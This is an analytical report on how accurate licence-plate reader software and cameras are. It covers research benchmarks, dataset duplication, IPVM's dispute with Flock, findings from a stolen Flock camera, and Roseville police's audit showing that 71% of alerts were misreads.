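*Recognition rates. "Unseen" means that TRBA had not trained on any images from that dataset.*

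The American evidence consists of only 106 test plates, all from datasets collected in California and published in 1999 and 2005. TRBA read 45 of the 46 Caltech plates correctly, but with so few plates, the true rate on similar images could be anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%.

The averages also give every dataset equal weight, regardless of size. CD-HARD, which accounts for most of the gap between 97.9% and 92.9%, has only 104 plates. Many are steeply tilted, and some come from places absent from the training data, such as Dubai and New South Wales. When every plate counts equally, TRBA's accuracy is about 97.1% on the familiar datasets and 97.7% on the unseen ones. The drop in the averages is therefore evidence of trouble with unfamiliar plate designs, but not of a five-point loss everywhere TRBA is installed.

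OpenALPR scored low on RodoSol-ALPR because it read only 43.0% of the motorcycle plates, which are smaller than car plates and have two rows of characters, compared with 95.6% of the car plates. It also read only 47.8% of plates with the new design that Brazil shares with Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay. TRBA had an advantage because it was trained on other images from the same toll booths. PKU and CLPD allow a fairer comparison because TRBA was not trained on either, and it scored about four points higher than OpenALPR on them.

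Four years earlier, the same TRBA model had scored 59.6% on RodoSol-ALPR. Laroca and colleagues attribute the high scores of 2026 mainly to straightening each plate before reading it and adding about 700,000 synthetic plate images to some 15,000 real ones. The 16 models averaged 88.1% on the familiar datasets with straightening alone and 96.4% with both changes. Synthetic images helped most when real ones were scarce. When trained on half of the real images, TRBA scored 74.0% without synthetic plates and 97.0% with them.

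*Layout-Independent License Plate Recognition via Integrated Vision and Language Models* (2025) reports still higher test accuracies of 97.12% on IR-LPR, 99.4% on AOLP and 99.93% on UFPR-ALPR. The UFPR-ALPR figure is hard to compare with TRBA's 94.0%. On the standard test set of 1,800 plates, one error gives 99.94% and two give 99.89%, so 99.93% must come from a different test set or a different way of counting. The paper also shows a Taiwanese plate on which the model read an 8 as a B and its language component couldn't correct the mistake, because letters and digits on those plates follow no clear order.

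None of these scores contradicts the 29% that Jalopnik reported from Roseville, because that figure is a share of alerts, not of all reads.

### When the same car appears in training and test images

A test should measure how a model handles plates it has never seen. Laroca, Estevam and colleagues (2023) found in *Do We Train on Test Data?* that several popular datasets do not. The same car often appears in more than one image, and researchers who split the images at random put some of its pictures in the training set and others in the test set. The backgrounds may differ, but these near-duplicates, as Laroca and colleagues call them, look almost identical once software has cropped and straightened the plate.

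Researchers commonly split AOLP, a dataset of 2,049 images from Taiwan, into training and test sets in two ways. In one split, 320 of the 683 test images (46.9%) had a near-duplicate in the training set, and in the other, 413 of 611 (67.6%) did. In CCPD, a much larger dataset collected from roadside parking in a Chinese city, 29,943 test images (19.1%) had a near-duplicate in the training set.

Laroca and colleagues then tested six models with the duplicates removed. For the second AOLP split they left the training images alone and took the 413 duplicates out of the test set. A model called CNNG had scored 98.91% on all 611 images, and it scored 96.80% on the 198 that remained. These two figures imply that it read about 99.9% of the duplicates correctly. It got roughly one plate in 1,000 wrong when it had already seen the car, and one in 31 when it had not. (The remaining plates might also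 be harder for some other reason.)

Every model's error rate at least doubled on both AOLP splits. The ranking also changed, with CNNG falling from first place to third on the second split. Researchers choose designs by such rankings, so they may have passed over models that generalise well but memorise less.

For CCPD, the researchers kept the same test images and removed the duplicates from the training set instead. The average recognition rate fell from 80.3% to 77.6%. The worst-affected model lost 5.2 percentage points, which meant it misread more than 8,000 additional plates on this test set.

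Later work has removed some of the overlap. The 2023 study had found that some cars appeared in both ChineseLP and CLPD, so a model could be trained on one dataset and tested on the same cars in the other. For the 2026 benchmark, Laroca and colleagues excluded the shared images from training. But they still divided AOLP in the traditional proportions, citing earlier studies, and split EnglishLP at random, although the 2023 study had also found near-duplicates in EnglishLP. TRBA's scores of 98.8% and 99.0% on these two datasets may therefore be too high. Its 97.3% on RodoSol-ALPR is more reliable, because the researchers had checked that no car in that dataset appears in both the training and test sets.

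### New cameras and unfamiliar typefaces

Removing duplicates still leaves training and test images that come from the same cameras and show the same plate designs. A company that installs cameras in a new state or country doesn't have that overlap. To imitate this situation, Laroca and colleagues trained 12 models on nine datasets in their 2022 study, then retrained them with each dataset left out in turn and tested them on the omitted one.

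| Dataset | Change to the test | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOLP, first split | No car in both training and test sets | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| AOLP, second split | Near-duplicates taken out of the test set | 98.6% | 96.6% |
| CCPD | Near-duplicates taken out of the training set | 80.3% | 77.6% |
| AOLP | No AOLP images in training | 90.8% | 62.7% |
| EnglishLP | No EnglishLP images in training | 80.4% | 63.6% |
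| RodoSol-ALPR | No RodoSol-ALPR images in training | 50.8% | 41.8% |
| SSIG-SegPlate | No SSIG-SegPlate images in training | 94.1% | 93.4% |
| All nine datasets | Each left out in turn | 82.4% | 74.5% |

*Average recognition rates, over six models in the first three rows (2023 study) and 12 in the others (2022 study).*

The 28-point drop on AOLP is far larger than the two or three points that near-duplicates account for. Laroca and colleagues attributed most of the errors to differences in typeface and details such as a coat of arms between the characters or a line beneath them. The images were often clear. TRBA read 7615RG as 7615BG and P63791 as PG379I when its training data excluded AOLP, but read both plates correctly when AOLP was included. The drop on SSIG-SegPlate was under one point, probably because the training data still included thousands of other Brazilian plates.

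In these tests, detection accuracy fell much less than reading accuracy on plates from unfamiliar datasets. The detector found 99.9% of plates when it had trained on images from the same datasets and 99.5% when it had not.

Another study, *A First Look at Dataset Bias in License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Santos and colleagues, 2022), suggests how models might come to depend on a particular dataset. The researchers trained a small model to guess which of eight datasets a plate image came from, four of them from Brazil and four from mainland China. It was right more than 95% of the time, even though the plates came from only two countries. A recognition model could use the same clues to identify a dataset and then favour the character patterns common in it. The researchers think most models probably do this, but the experiment shows only that the clues exist.

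The 2026 benchmark offers some support for their view. Models that learn which characters to expect in each position on a plate did well on familiar datasets, but their scores fell the most on unseen ones. CNNG's average, for example, fell from 96.9% to 86.4%. The average for Fast-OCR, which detects each character separately, fell less, from 94.6% to 90.2%.

Changing only the camera may matter less. *LPLCv2* (2026) compared results when images from the same camera could appear in both the training and test sets with results when they could not, and the scores differed by at most about one percentage point. The software was judging how legible a plate is, which is easier than reading it. Still, the result fits the 2022 finding that typefaces and layouts cause most of the trouble. If so, switching to a camera on another street in the same state would cause less trouble than moving the same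 camera to another state.

### Blurred plates and invented characters

Most of these datasets contain plates that a person can read. Laroca and colleagues discarded 28 images from their 2022 study because the plates were impossible to recognise. They left CCPD out of the 2026 benchmark partly because heavy compression makes many of its plates hard to read. These choices are reasonable for comparing models, but they exclude the images on which software fails most often.

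In the version of CCPD without duplicates, TRBA read 98.1% of the plates photographed in bad weather but only 38.7% of those in the blurred group. CNNG was the best model on blurred plates, at 73.4%. According to Laroca and colleagues, researchers have done too little work on low-quality images, which often arise in criminal investigations where a plate remains unclear in every frame of a video.

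Investigators may want to sharpen a small or blurred image with super-resolution software, which produces a larger, clearer one. Many different sharp images would look the same after blurring, so the software produces whichever one its training data make most likely.

In the RodoSol-ALPR dataset, P appears in the first position much more often than B or R, and Laroca and colleagues warn that a model trained only on this dataset might learn to always answer P. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of the training plates begin with P, 20% with B and 20% with R, and that blur has made the three letters indistinguishable. Enhancement software that must produce one sharp picture will draw a P and be wrong 40% of the time. A recognition model might then read the enhanced picture as P with a confidence score of 0.99. The score measures how clear the enhanced letter is, and the original image contains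 no evidence for P over B or R.

Image generators can also produce characters that don't exist. For the 2026 benchmark, Laroca and colleagues used one to create synthetic training plates from a chosen text, not to repair blurred photographs. Many of the results had distorted characters, including some that combined features of a 0 and an 8. The researchers removed most of these defects by keeping only the images that a recognition model read with the highest confidence. In an investigation, though, nobody knows the true text, and this kind of filter would favour a sharp but wrong character over a blurred one.

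Combining several frames of a video can add real detail, because each frame can contain details that the others lack, while enhancing a single frame adds only what the software learned from other plates. An investigator with a single frame would do better to keep the original image and list every text that fits it. Software that rates legibility, the subject of *LPLCv2*, could also stop a system from reading plates that are too unclear.

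### Counting plates that aren't there

Detection precision counts false plate detections, which recognition scores leave out. In the 2026 benchmark, the general-purpose detector YOLOv4-CSP had an average precision of 97.4%, while IWPOD-NET, a detector built specifically for plates, had 73.9%.

On the 8,000 test plates of RodoSol-ALPR, these rates amount to about 30 false boxes for YOLOv4-CSP and about 2,200 for IWPOD-NET. Some false boxes in the benchmark were real but unlabelled plates in the background, and a badly placed box around a labelled plate also counts as false. Neither explanation can account for most of IWPOD-NET's errors here, because YOLOv4-CSP would probably have found the unlabelled plates too, and IWPOD-NET drew an accurate box around 99.6% of the labelled ones.

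Laroca and colleagues found that raising the detection threshold excluded many real plates. IWPOD-NET's designers apply it only to parts of the image where another model has already found a vehicle. This should exclude shop lettering and road signs, but not stickers and radiator grilles, which are on the vehicle.

Precision on these datasets doesn't measure how often a roadside camera would mistake something else for a plate, because the images were chosen for their plates and the rates aren't broken down by object. A test of this would need images without any visible plate, such as empty roads and vehicles whose plates are hidden. It should also include infrared images, because reflective stickers and signs stand out in them. Testers would have to label every real plate, including those in the background, and record what each false detection contained. They would also have to run the recognition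 model on each false detection, because a sticker read as a valid plate number can do more harm than one read as nonsense.

To estimate how often false plates occur, testers should sample ordinary footage. A collection of especially plate-like stickers is useful for comparing detectors but would greatly exaggerate the rate. The sample also has to be large. If testers see no errors in *n* independent vehicle passes, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one pass in 10,000 produces a false plate, they would need about 30,000 passes without an error. At the British average of 5,000 reads per camera per day, one camera could collect that many in under a week, though labelling them would take far longer.

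*Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, November 2026) describes a simulation of Allentown, Pennsylvania, with about 125,000 residents and 74 plate readers. The simulation treats plates that aren't there as a separate kind of error. It is designed to test whether language models can investigate crimes from records, so the records need to contain realistic mistakes.

| Lighting | Plate captured | Read correctly | Misread | Unreadable | Spurious read |
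|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 99.0% | 97.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.15% |
| Night, with infrared | 99.5% | 98.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Twilight | 97.5% | 93.0% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 0.30% |

*Probabilities in the simulation. The three middle columns apply to captured plates, and the last to vehicles with no plate on the side facing the camera.*

These are modelling assumptions, and Semenov and Dorofeev cite no measurements for them. The simulation also makes errors more common when cars follow each other closely or pass quickly, and the chance of a misread doubles if the gap between two cars is under 0.6 seconds. In 82% of misreads the software changes one character, usually to a similar one, and the result can be the plate of another real vehicle in the city.

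Correct reads receive a confidence score of around 0.95, misreads of one character about 0.82 and spurious reads about 0.45. The scores are sensibly assumed to vary enough for the ranges to overlap, so a wrong read can score higher than a right one and an analyst cannot remove every error with a threshold.

The simulation treats spurious reads less realistically. They occur only when no plate faces the camera, and each produces a random Pennsylvania-style plate number. A real bumper sticker usually sits near a real plate and may produce the same text each time the car passes. The assumptions also make spurious reads very rare. If 1% of 10,000 daytime vehicles had no visible plate, the simulation would produce about 196 misreads and 0.15 spurious reads. That ratio follows from the numbers the designers chose, so it is not evidence that cameras seldom mistake other objects for plates.

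### IPVM's tests and Flock's response

Benchmarks test software on stored images, so they don't measure how well the camera a police department buys will work beside a road. IPVM, a publication that tests security equipment, examines complete products and is the source of an often repeated claim that about one plate in ten was assigned to the wrong state. Gadget Review's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*, an article about Flock, says that a 2021 IPVM test found "roughly 10% state misreads". The characters on those plates may still have been read correctly.

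The figure is second-hand, and its usefulness depends on the number of plates tested and the mix of cars, which a percentage alone doesn't show. Ten errors among 100 plates would be compatible with a true error rate between 5.5% and 17.4%, while 100 errors among 1,000 would narrow the range to between 8.3% and 12.0%. A system that labels every plate as local will make few mistakes far from a state border, where most cars are local. The result also dates from 2021, so it doesn't measure the cameras and software that Flock supplies in 2026.

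IPVM has had trouble repeating the test. In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Minnesota complained that Flock had "steadfastly refused" to let IPVM obtain a plate reader, although IPVM had tested all of Flock's major competitors. IPVM wrote the same year, in *Flock Retracts False Statement About IPVM, Explains Position*, that it had repeatedly offered to pay full price over the previous two years and that Flock had blocked every purchase. If the ACLU is right that Flock never let IPVM have a camera, the 2021 figure must have come from equipment or images that IPVM obtained some other way. But IPVM's account covers only the previous two years, so it could have tested a camera before the refusals began.

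Flock's published replies concern IPVM's methods in general rather than the 10% figure. A spokesperson told a Texas newspaper that IPVM tested cameras in an indoor laboratory in Philadelphia. She later withdrew the word "indoor" but maintained that a controlled test at one point in time doesn't reflect conditions on the street. IPVM answered that it had never tested in Philadelphia and that it tests outdoors in different light and weather and at various angles and speeds. Flock's marketing chief then argued that the company is "not a camera provider" and that testing pixels and resolution misses the value of a citywide system in which devices and software work together.

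One test can't represent every road, and police may solve crimes with a system that often gets a plate's state wrong. A buyer can't learn from either point how often those errors occur. Tests in more places would answer the first objection. IPVM asked Flock whether it could run one with a police agency or a community, but Flock did not respond.

IPVM's newer ranking of plate readers, which was recent at the time of the 2024 dispute, covers products from Avigilon Alta, Axis, Genetec, Hanwha, Motorola, Rekor and Verkada, but not Flock. Flock cites independent evaluations that found its accuracy to be 96% for counting vehicles and 92% for sorting them into types, according to APH Networks' *Flock's AI Cameras May Have Misread Over 70% of License Plates*, but neither figure measures plate reading.

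## Signs, stickers and graphics taken for plates: data recovered from cameras

IPVM could not buy a Flock plate reader to test. A hacker group calling itself stegan0gram took one down from above a road and copied nearly everything stored on it. The group gave the files to the news site 404 Media and to Distributed Denial of Secrets, a non-profit that publishes leaked data. Distributed Denial of Secrets passed them to WIRED magazine. The two newsrooms analysed the files together and published their findings on 16 September 2026. Cox wrote 404 Media's article.

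The analysis covers one camera. Lee (2026), in *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*, examined the same files and concluded that the camera had very likely hung in Wauwatosa, a suburb of Milwaukee, Wisconsin. The camera's system software dated from 5 June 2025.

This evidence needs some care because it comes from people who took the device illegally and could have altered the files. But Distributed Denial of Secrets has published the files, so anyone can check the newsrooms' work, and in its statement to reporters Flock did not dispute that the files were genuine.

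### What the files contain

The newsrooms worked from video clips, activity logs and the camera's software, including its detection models, but much of the camera's most sensitive storage stayed encrypted. Several of the figures drawn from this material are easy to confuse.

| Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 27,321 | Silent video clips of one to two seconds | Recovered files |
| About 50,200 | Vehicles photographed | Logs covering about 21 days |
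| About 1.6 million | Still images the camera generated | The same logs |
| About 28 | Images of a typical vehicle (over 100 for some) | The same logs |
| More than 27,000 | Errors when saving full-resolution images | Logs |
| 11 | Clips in which the software found people | Tests on the recovered clips |

TechRadar's *Hackers extracted a ‘near-complete copy’ of a Flock camera’s storage drive* states that the hackers extracted 1.6 million images. That number comes from the logs, which show that the camera made the images but not that the files were still there to copy. TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) distinguishes between logged images and recovered files. It adds that the clips have a resolution of 1024 by 768 pixels, lower than that of the still images.

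The 21 days probably include part-days or times when the camera was off, which may explain why the daily figures look inconsistent. Dividing 50,200 vehicles by 21 days gives about 2,400 a day, but the joint report, quoted in Townhall's *Hackers Reveal the Terrifying Truth About the Flock Surveillance State* (2026), puts a typical day at around 3,300 and the busiest at 4,454. Blaze Media's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) reports that the software checks every two minutes that the camera is running and writes "Who's a good boy?!" in the log, and that this message appeared more than 12,000 times. At two minutes each, 12,000 checks cover nearly 17 days of running time, which works out to about 3,000 vehicles a day.

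The number of images per vehicle is higher than Flock's own account suggests, which *How Do Flock Cameras Work?* (Krome, 2026) gives as 6 to 12 frames per pass. The two figures may count different things, because the camera takes pictures at different exposures, some for the plate and some for the wider scene, and then selects the useful ones to send. Flock's figure could refer to moments in the burst or to uploaded images.

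This camera made nearly 100,000 images a day and had to clear its storage constantly, but it sometimes ran out of space. Its logs contain more than 27,000 "no space left on device" errors, along with tens of thousands of related errors, crashes and reboots.

These failures affect the capture rate. If each error lost one image, the losses equal about 1.7% of the number of images the camera logged. Losses spread evenly would hardly matter, because a typical vehicle would still have 27 of its 28 images. But storage that is full for one image is probably full for the next. If the errors wiped out whole bursts of 28, they affected about 960 vehicles, or 2% of the total, which would alone account for all the misses allowed by Flock's claim to capture more than 98% of plates. The true effect could be smaller, since the camera may have uploaded smaller versions of images that it failed to save at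 full resolution. But cars that passed during a reboot may not appear in the logs.

*Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Flock said in 2025 that images remained on a camera only briefly after upload. At one clip per vehicle, the 27,321 clips would cover about eight typical days of traffic. According to TechSpot, this seems to contradict Flock's statement, and it does if the camera had already uploaded the clips. If the camera never uploads them, the statement could be literally true and still mislead people about what a stolen camera would reveal.

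### Bumper stickers, dealer frames and a flag patch

The software on the camera detects vehicles, plates, people and bicycles. Cox reports that it sometimes also isolated bumper stickers and other graphics. Blaze Media's account of the joint report also lists the frames that car dealers put around plates. In one clip, the detector mistook an American flag patch on a passing motorcycle's saddlebag for a plate and cropped it.

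These false plate detections came from a camera in use on a public road, which confirms that the error occurs outside the laboratory. A flag patch is a small bordered rectangle with regular marks inside it, and on a saddlebag it sits close to where a motorcycle's plate would be.

The patch, which most of the coverage repeats as its example, is probably one of the less harmful cases. It has no letters or digits, so plate-reading software should return nothing or a low-confidence result. A bumper sticker in block capitals has characters the software can read, so its text is more likely to be kept as a plate read.

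A dealer frame surrounds a real plate, so a box around the frame usually contains the plate too. If the frame extends 1 cm beyond a 30 by 15 cm plate on every side, the two boxes' overlap (IoU) is 450/544, or 0.83, which would be a correct detection under the benchmarks in the previous section. It can still cause a misread, because the crop includes the dealer's name and the reading software may add some of those letters to the plate number. A box around only the strip with the dealer's name would be a false detection. The published accounts do not separate the two cases.

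Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera* reports that WIRED ran the recovered models on test footage, and the flag patch comes from a video. The newsrooms may therefore have seen the false crop when they reran the detector on a clip, instead of finding a crop that the camera had made on the road. If so, the test conditions differed from normal operation. The clips are less sharp than the still images, and blur can remove the details that distinguish a patch from a plate. The score threshold may also have been different. The test would still show that Flock's detector can make this mistake, though perhaps not that the camera made it when the motorcycle went by.

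Flock collects some stickers on purpose. Schneier (2026), in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, quotes a 2024 company presentation that offers police a "Vehicle Fingerprint", with data on a car's decals, bumper stickers and racks. A picture of a sticker in Flock's database therefore does not prove an error. But the recovered camera's detector had no class for stickers, so any sticker it boxed as a plate was mislabelled, however Flock's servers might later use the picture.

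### What can happen to a false crop

A false crop does not necessarily lead to a false read, because the software on this camera only finds and crops possible plates. It sends the selected pictures and other data to Flock over the mobile phone network, and the company's servers appear to read the plate and identify the vehicle's make, model and colour. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers find encryption keys stored on stolen Flock camera despite company's denials* adds that the original images are sent with the crops, so a server could re-analyse the whole car.

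The hackers did not get into those servers, so nobody outside Flock knows what the servers do with the picture of a sticker. A server might reject it because it contains no plausible plate number, or use the text from a second crop that shows the real plate. It might store the sticker's text as an odd read that nobody looks at. In the worst case, it reads the lettering as a valid plate number that matches an entry on a hot list.

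A hypothetical example shows how much the server's behaviour matters. Suppose 3,300 vehicles pass a camera each day and one in 100 produces a false crop, which makes 33 false crops a day. If the server rejects nine out of ten, about three a day become false reads. If one in 1,000 of those false reads matches the hot list, the same rate used earlier for misreads, the camera causes one false alert about every ten months.

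Misreads of real plates would cause far more false alerts on the same camera. At 95% read accuracy, 3,300 reads include 165 misreads a day, and the same matching rate gives a false alert every six days. The 33 false crops would cause only one false alert a month, even if the server accepted them all. The real figure would probably be lower, since most sticker text isn't formatted like a plate number.

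So the recovered crops should not be used to explain the high share of wrong alerts in Roseville. They more likely affect the database. Three false reads a day add up to about 1,200 a year from one camera, each with a time and place, and a search for the right word might find them.

Blaze Media goes further than the evidence when it suggests that the devices may be struggling with their most critical task. The joint report says that the software "sometimes" isolated stickers and graphics. Neither that finding nor the flag patch shows how well Flock reads the plates its cameras do find.

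### Could the files yield an error rate?

The newsrooms gave examples of false plate detections but no count. Calculating an error rate requires a count and a denominator, and to get them someone would have to go through the clips and mark every real plate.

The published files make such a study possible. The 27,321 clips come close to the roughly 30,000 vehicle passes called for in the previous section, and they show ordinary traffic rather than images a researcher chose for their plates. If labellers found false crops in 1% of the clips, and the clips were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.1 percentage points.

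But they aren't fully independent. A commuter with a plate-like sticker may appear in a dozen clips and produce the same false crop each time. The footage also contains only vehicle detections, so it would miss a sign that the detector mistakes for a plate when the road is empty. And it shows real people's cars and plates, recorded without their agreement, which is a good reason for a university to hesitate before using it.

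Even a careful count would describe only one camera. The United States has more than 140,000 plate readers, according to figures Blaze Media cites from DeFlock, a project that maps them. Flock runs 81% of these, or about 113,000 cameras, at different heights and angles and beside different kinds of road. According to the joint report, the traffic figures would vary considerably from place to place. False detections would also vary, for instance with the number of motorcycles or whether a shop sign is in view.

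Another limit is that the system software was about 15 months old when the newsrooms published. Some of the roughly 20 Flock apps on the camera also receive updates, so newer cameras may use a different detector. Only Flock could say whether a later version still mistakes the flag patch for a plate.

In the statement reported by Blaze Media and TechSpot, Flock neither confirmed nor denied the false crops or the person detector. It said that removing or tampering with its cameras is illegal, that nobody had reported a problem through its programme for disclosing security flaws, and that it lacked enough detail to assess the claims. This is a reasonable answer to an allegation about security, but the false crops and the person detector are not security flaws.

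The number of articles about the camera adds little weight to the findings, because TechSpot, Tom's Hardware, Digital Trends and others relied on the same joint report. *Hackers Figured Out How Flock Camera Systems Actually Work* (Wieland, 2026), published six weeks later, relied on it too. Lee examined the files independently, but looked for security weaknesses, not false plate detections.

### The person detector

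When the camera's software finds a person, it records the person's position in the image and a confidence score. When the newsrooms tested the recovered models, the software found a person in a selfie and people in 11 of the recovered clips. All the people it found in the clips were riding motorcycles.

Eleven clips out of 27,321 is about one in 2,500. Tom's Hardware reported this as 11 people, but the counts could differ because a motorcycle can carry two people and the same rider can pass more than once. It also described the camera as having detected them over 21 days, whereas TechSpot attributes the result to tests on the clips.

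The number is low because the camera pointed at a road and the clips recorded vehicles, and motorcyclists are the only motorists who aren't behind glass and metal. A camera at a crossing or beside a pavement would record many more people, so the figure doesn't show how much Flock's network records about pedestrians. It also doesn't show how good the detector is, since nobody has reported how many people visible in the clips went undetected.

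The newsrooms did not establish what the person detector is for. It might help the camera choose which pictures to send, help it tell a motorcycle from a small car, or make people searchable. Krome reports that Flock says its plate readers are not designed to search for people. However, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, police have used Flock's search tool to look for people at least hundreds of times.

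Person detection finds people in an image, while facial recognition compares a face with stored faces to identify the person. The newsrooms found no evidence of facial recognition on the camera beyond functions that come with Android, its operating system, and Tom's Hardware reports that the camera did not use those. This agrees with Flock's claim, quoted in BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*, that its plate-reading system "does not recognize faces or identify people".

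The finding covers only what the newsrooms could examine. Part of the storage remained encrypted, and the camera sends its pictures to servers they did not see. Inspecting the device could not rule out facial recognition on a server, though nothing in the recovered files suggests it.

### How image labellers shape these errors

Whether a detector accepts a sticker as a plate depends largely on its training examples, which people have to label. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* describes another leak, in which Flock accidentally exposed training materials for its labellers and a panel that tracked their work. Flock had hired workers through Upwork, a freelancing website, and some of them were in the Philippines. The materials explained how to review and categorise footage, including images of people and vehicles in the United States.

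404 Media was mainly concerned with who can see the footage and where those people are. But labels also decide what a detector learns to accept. Take the invented sticker from the first section of this report, to which the detector gave a plate score of 0.65 and a background score of 0.29. During training, software compares such scores with the labeller's answer and calculates a loss, a number that is larger the further the model was from that answer. A common formula is

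loss = −ln(score of the labelled class).

If the labeller correctly leaves the sticker unmarked, the target class is background and the loss is −ln 0.29, or about 1.24. Training then lowers the plate score of similar objects, which can make the model better at rejecting stickers. If a hurried labeller draws a plate box around the sticker, the target class is plate and the loss is −ln 0.65, or about 0.43. Training then raises the plate score further, and the model can get worse at rejecting stickers.

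Labellers need clear instructions for the many doubtful cases, such as whether a box should include the dealer's frame and what to do with a paper temporary tag or a plate too blurred to read. If some labellers include the frame and others don't, the detector learns to draw boxes somewhere in between, and its crops may contain part of the dealer's name.

Developers can also improve a detector by collecting its false crops, such as stickers and patches, labelling them as background and retraining it. This works best with pictures from the road, which include objects, such as saddlebags, that few people would think to add to a training set. However, a detector that learns to reject stickers too broadly may start to miss unusual real plates.

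The leaked materials show that people review footage for Flock's models, but not how often those people make mistakes. There is no evidence that bad labels caused the flag patch error. The detector's training data might simply have contained very few flag patches. Relying on human labellers is normal in computer vision, so the point about labels applies to any maker's plate reader, though the leak concerns only Flock.

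### Yard signs and T-shirts in a commercial database

The detector on the recovered camera crops something that isn't a plate. The lettering in such a crop can then become searchable text, as WIRED found in an earlier investigation of another company's system, *License Plate Readers Are Creating a US-Wide Database of More Than Just Cars* (October 2024). The database belongs to DRN Data, a subsidiary of Motorola Solutions, and its customers include private investigators, insurers and firms that repossess cars.

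Julia Weist, an artist who works with restricted databases, shared search results with WIRED. Searches for politicians' names returned photographs of campaign signs outside homes and political stickers on cars. Other photographs showed people wearing T-shirts with text. The results included the date, time and location of each picture.

A yard sign turns up in such a search only if the detector mistakes it for a plate, the reading software returns its words, and the database keeps them. A format check would have removed many of these results, but a politician's surname can also be a valid personalised plate, so a company that wants to record every such plate has a reason to keep the text.

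Camera position also matters. DRN's cameras are mounted on vehicles that drive through residential streets, past front gardens and people on the pavement. A fixed camera above a road mostly sees traffic, which may be why nearly all the reported false crops from the Flock camera showed things attached to vehicles.

Weist found the signs by searching for words that signs are likely to carry, so the results do not give an error rate either. A very small share of such pictures in a database of billions of records would be enough to produce these results.

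A false alert is unlikely here, because a candidate's name is seldom on a list of stolen cars. The harm comes from searches, because a customer who types in a name can get addresses where people displayed their political views, although nobody designed the system to collect this information. DRN could remove most of these records by rejecting pictures without a real plate. That would not affect the sticker searches in the Flock presentation that Schneier quotes, because Flock records the stickers deliberately.

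## Police audits of false alerts

Stray crops and photographs of yard signs show that plate readers make mistakes, but measuring how often an alert sends police after the wrong car requires checking the alerts. Police in Roseville, a Californian city near Sacramento, checked two years of alerts from their Flock cameras and counted the misreads. In Los Angeles, the Police Commission's inspector general reviewed two months of alerts from cameras inside patrol cars, made by Axon Enterprise, and counted cars that were on a hot list but turned out not to be stolen.

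### Roseville's 1,427 alerts

The Roseville Police Department reported online that 1,011 (71%) of its 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles were misreads and 416 (29%) were correct matches. According to the department, none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest. Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026), which summarises reporting by Business Insider, dates the alerts to 2023 and 2024. That is about two alerts a day citywide, and nearly ten misreads a week.

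The department's page does not describe its audit method, but it may have used its normal procedure, in which a dispatcher compares the photographed plate with the hot-list entry for each alert. That comparison exposes most misreads, though some alerts are harder to classify. The records that Business Insider obtained include plates assigned to the wrong state, which a reviewer might or might not count as misreads. Flock also deliberately sends alerts for partial matches, even when the software has read the whole plate, as its representative explained in remarks reposted on Schneier's blog. A reviewer could still record such an alert as a misread. Roseville deletes its plate data after 60 days, so rechecking the alerts now would be difficult.

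In the 416 correct matches, the plate was on the list, but the department doesn't say how many of those cars were still wanted. Some may have been stolen cars that their owners had already got back, so alert precision was at most 29%.

Roseville's checks make its claim of no wrongful stops plausible. The dispatcher first compares the plates, which should catch misreads, then calls the agency that made the entry to ask whether it still wants the car, which should catch outdated entries. Officers then look for the vehicle, compare the physical plate with the entry and read the number back to the dispatcher. They may stop the driver only after the department confirms an active criminal violation. With no wrongful stops in 1,011 misreads, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, provided the department would know about every stop. Davis Vanguard reports a slightly weaker claim, that the department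 is not aware of any wrongful stops.

California law doesn't require officers to verify an alert before a stop. Jalopnik lists six states that do: Kentucky, Montana, New Hampshire, Oregon, Virginia and Washington. Roseville's result is therefore weak evidence of what happens to drivers in a city with the same cameras and looser rules.

The department also stresses that the 71% applies to automatic alerts and not to searches that officers run themselves. This is true, but a search for an exact plate number can produce the same errors, because it makes the same comparison as a hot list check, only after the cameras have read the plates. If the wanted car never passed a Roseville camera, every result will be a misread of some other car. Searches by colour or model work differently, and the review contains no evidence about them.

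### One driver's plate, and the cars that got away

One Roseville man's car caused at least six of the false alerts because the software read a 9 on his plate as an 8. He removed his plate cover after officials suspected it was the cause, but the alerts continued. According to Sims in *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong*, a police supervisor joked about having memorised the number. Jalopnik reports that officers now know to ignore alerts for this plate and asks what would happen if somebody stole the car.

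Six alerts are only 0.6% of the 1,011 misreads, so this driver does not explain why 71% of alerts were misreads. But other cars may also have caused repeated alerts, and the published totals count alerts, not cars. In an extreme case, every misread car would have set off six alerts, and every correct alert would have concerned a different car. The misreads would then come from about 169 cars and the correct matches from 416, so about 71% of the flagged cars would have been flagged correctly. The real share is probably much lower, because a stolen car can also pass several cameras. A count of separate plates would show whether Roseville's misreads are concentrated among a few drivers or spread across many.

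The totals also leave out cars that the system missed. Davis Vanguard describes cameras failing to identify vehicles that police were looking for in connection with mailbox burglaries, a deli break-in and reckless driving. Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026) quotes an email in which a Flock product manager apologised to the supervisor for missed reads. The manager said he was writing software to detect missed cars automatically "so that we do not need to rely on customers to tell us".

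### Flock's explanation

A Flock spokeswoman attributed part of the problem to a "particularly unique deployment" the city had requested. Roseville photographs only the backs of vehicles, to avoid recording drivers' faces. Flock also said that the city had older hardware and that its cameras were higher and further from traffic than the company usually recommends. Carscoops presents the height and distance as Roseville's request too, but the statement Techdirt quotes doesn't make clear who chose them.

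Distance is the most convincing part of this explanation. With the same lens, a plate at twice the distance is half as wide in the image. If its width falls from 100 pixels to 50, each character on a seven-character plate is about 7 pixels wide instead of 14, and the small gap that distinguishes a 9 from an 8 may disappear.

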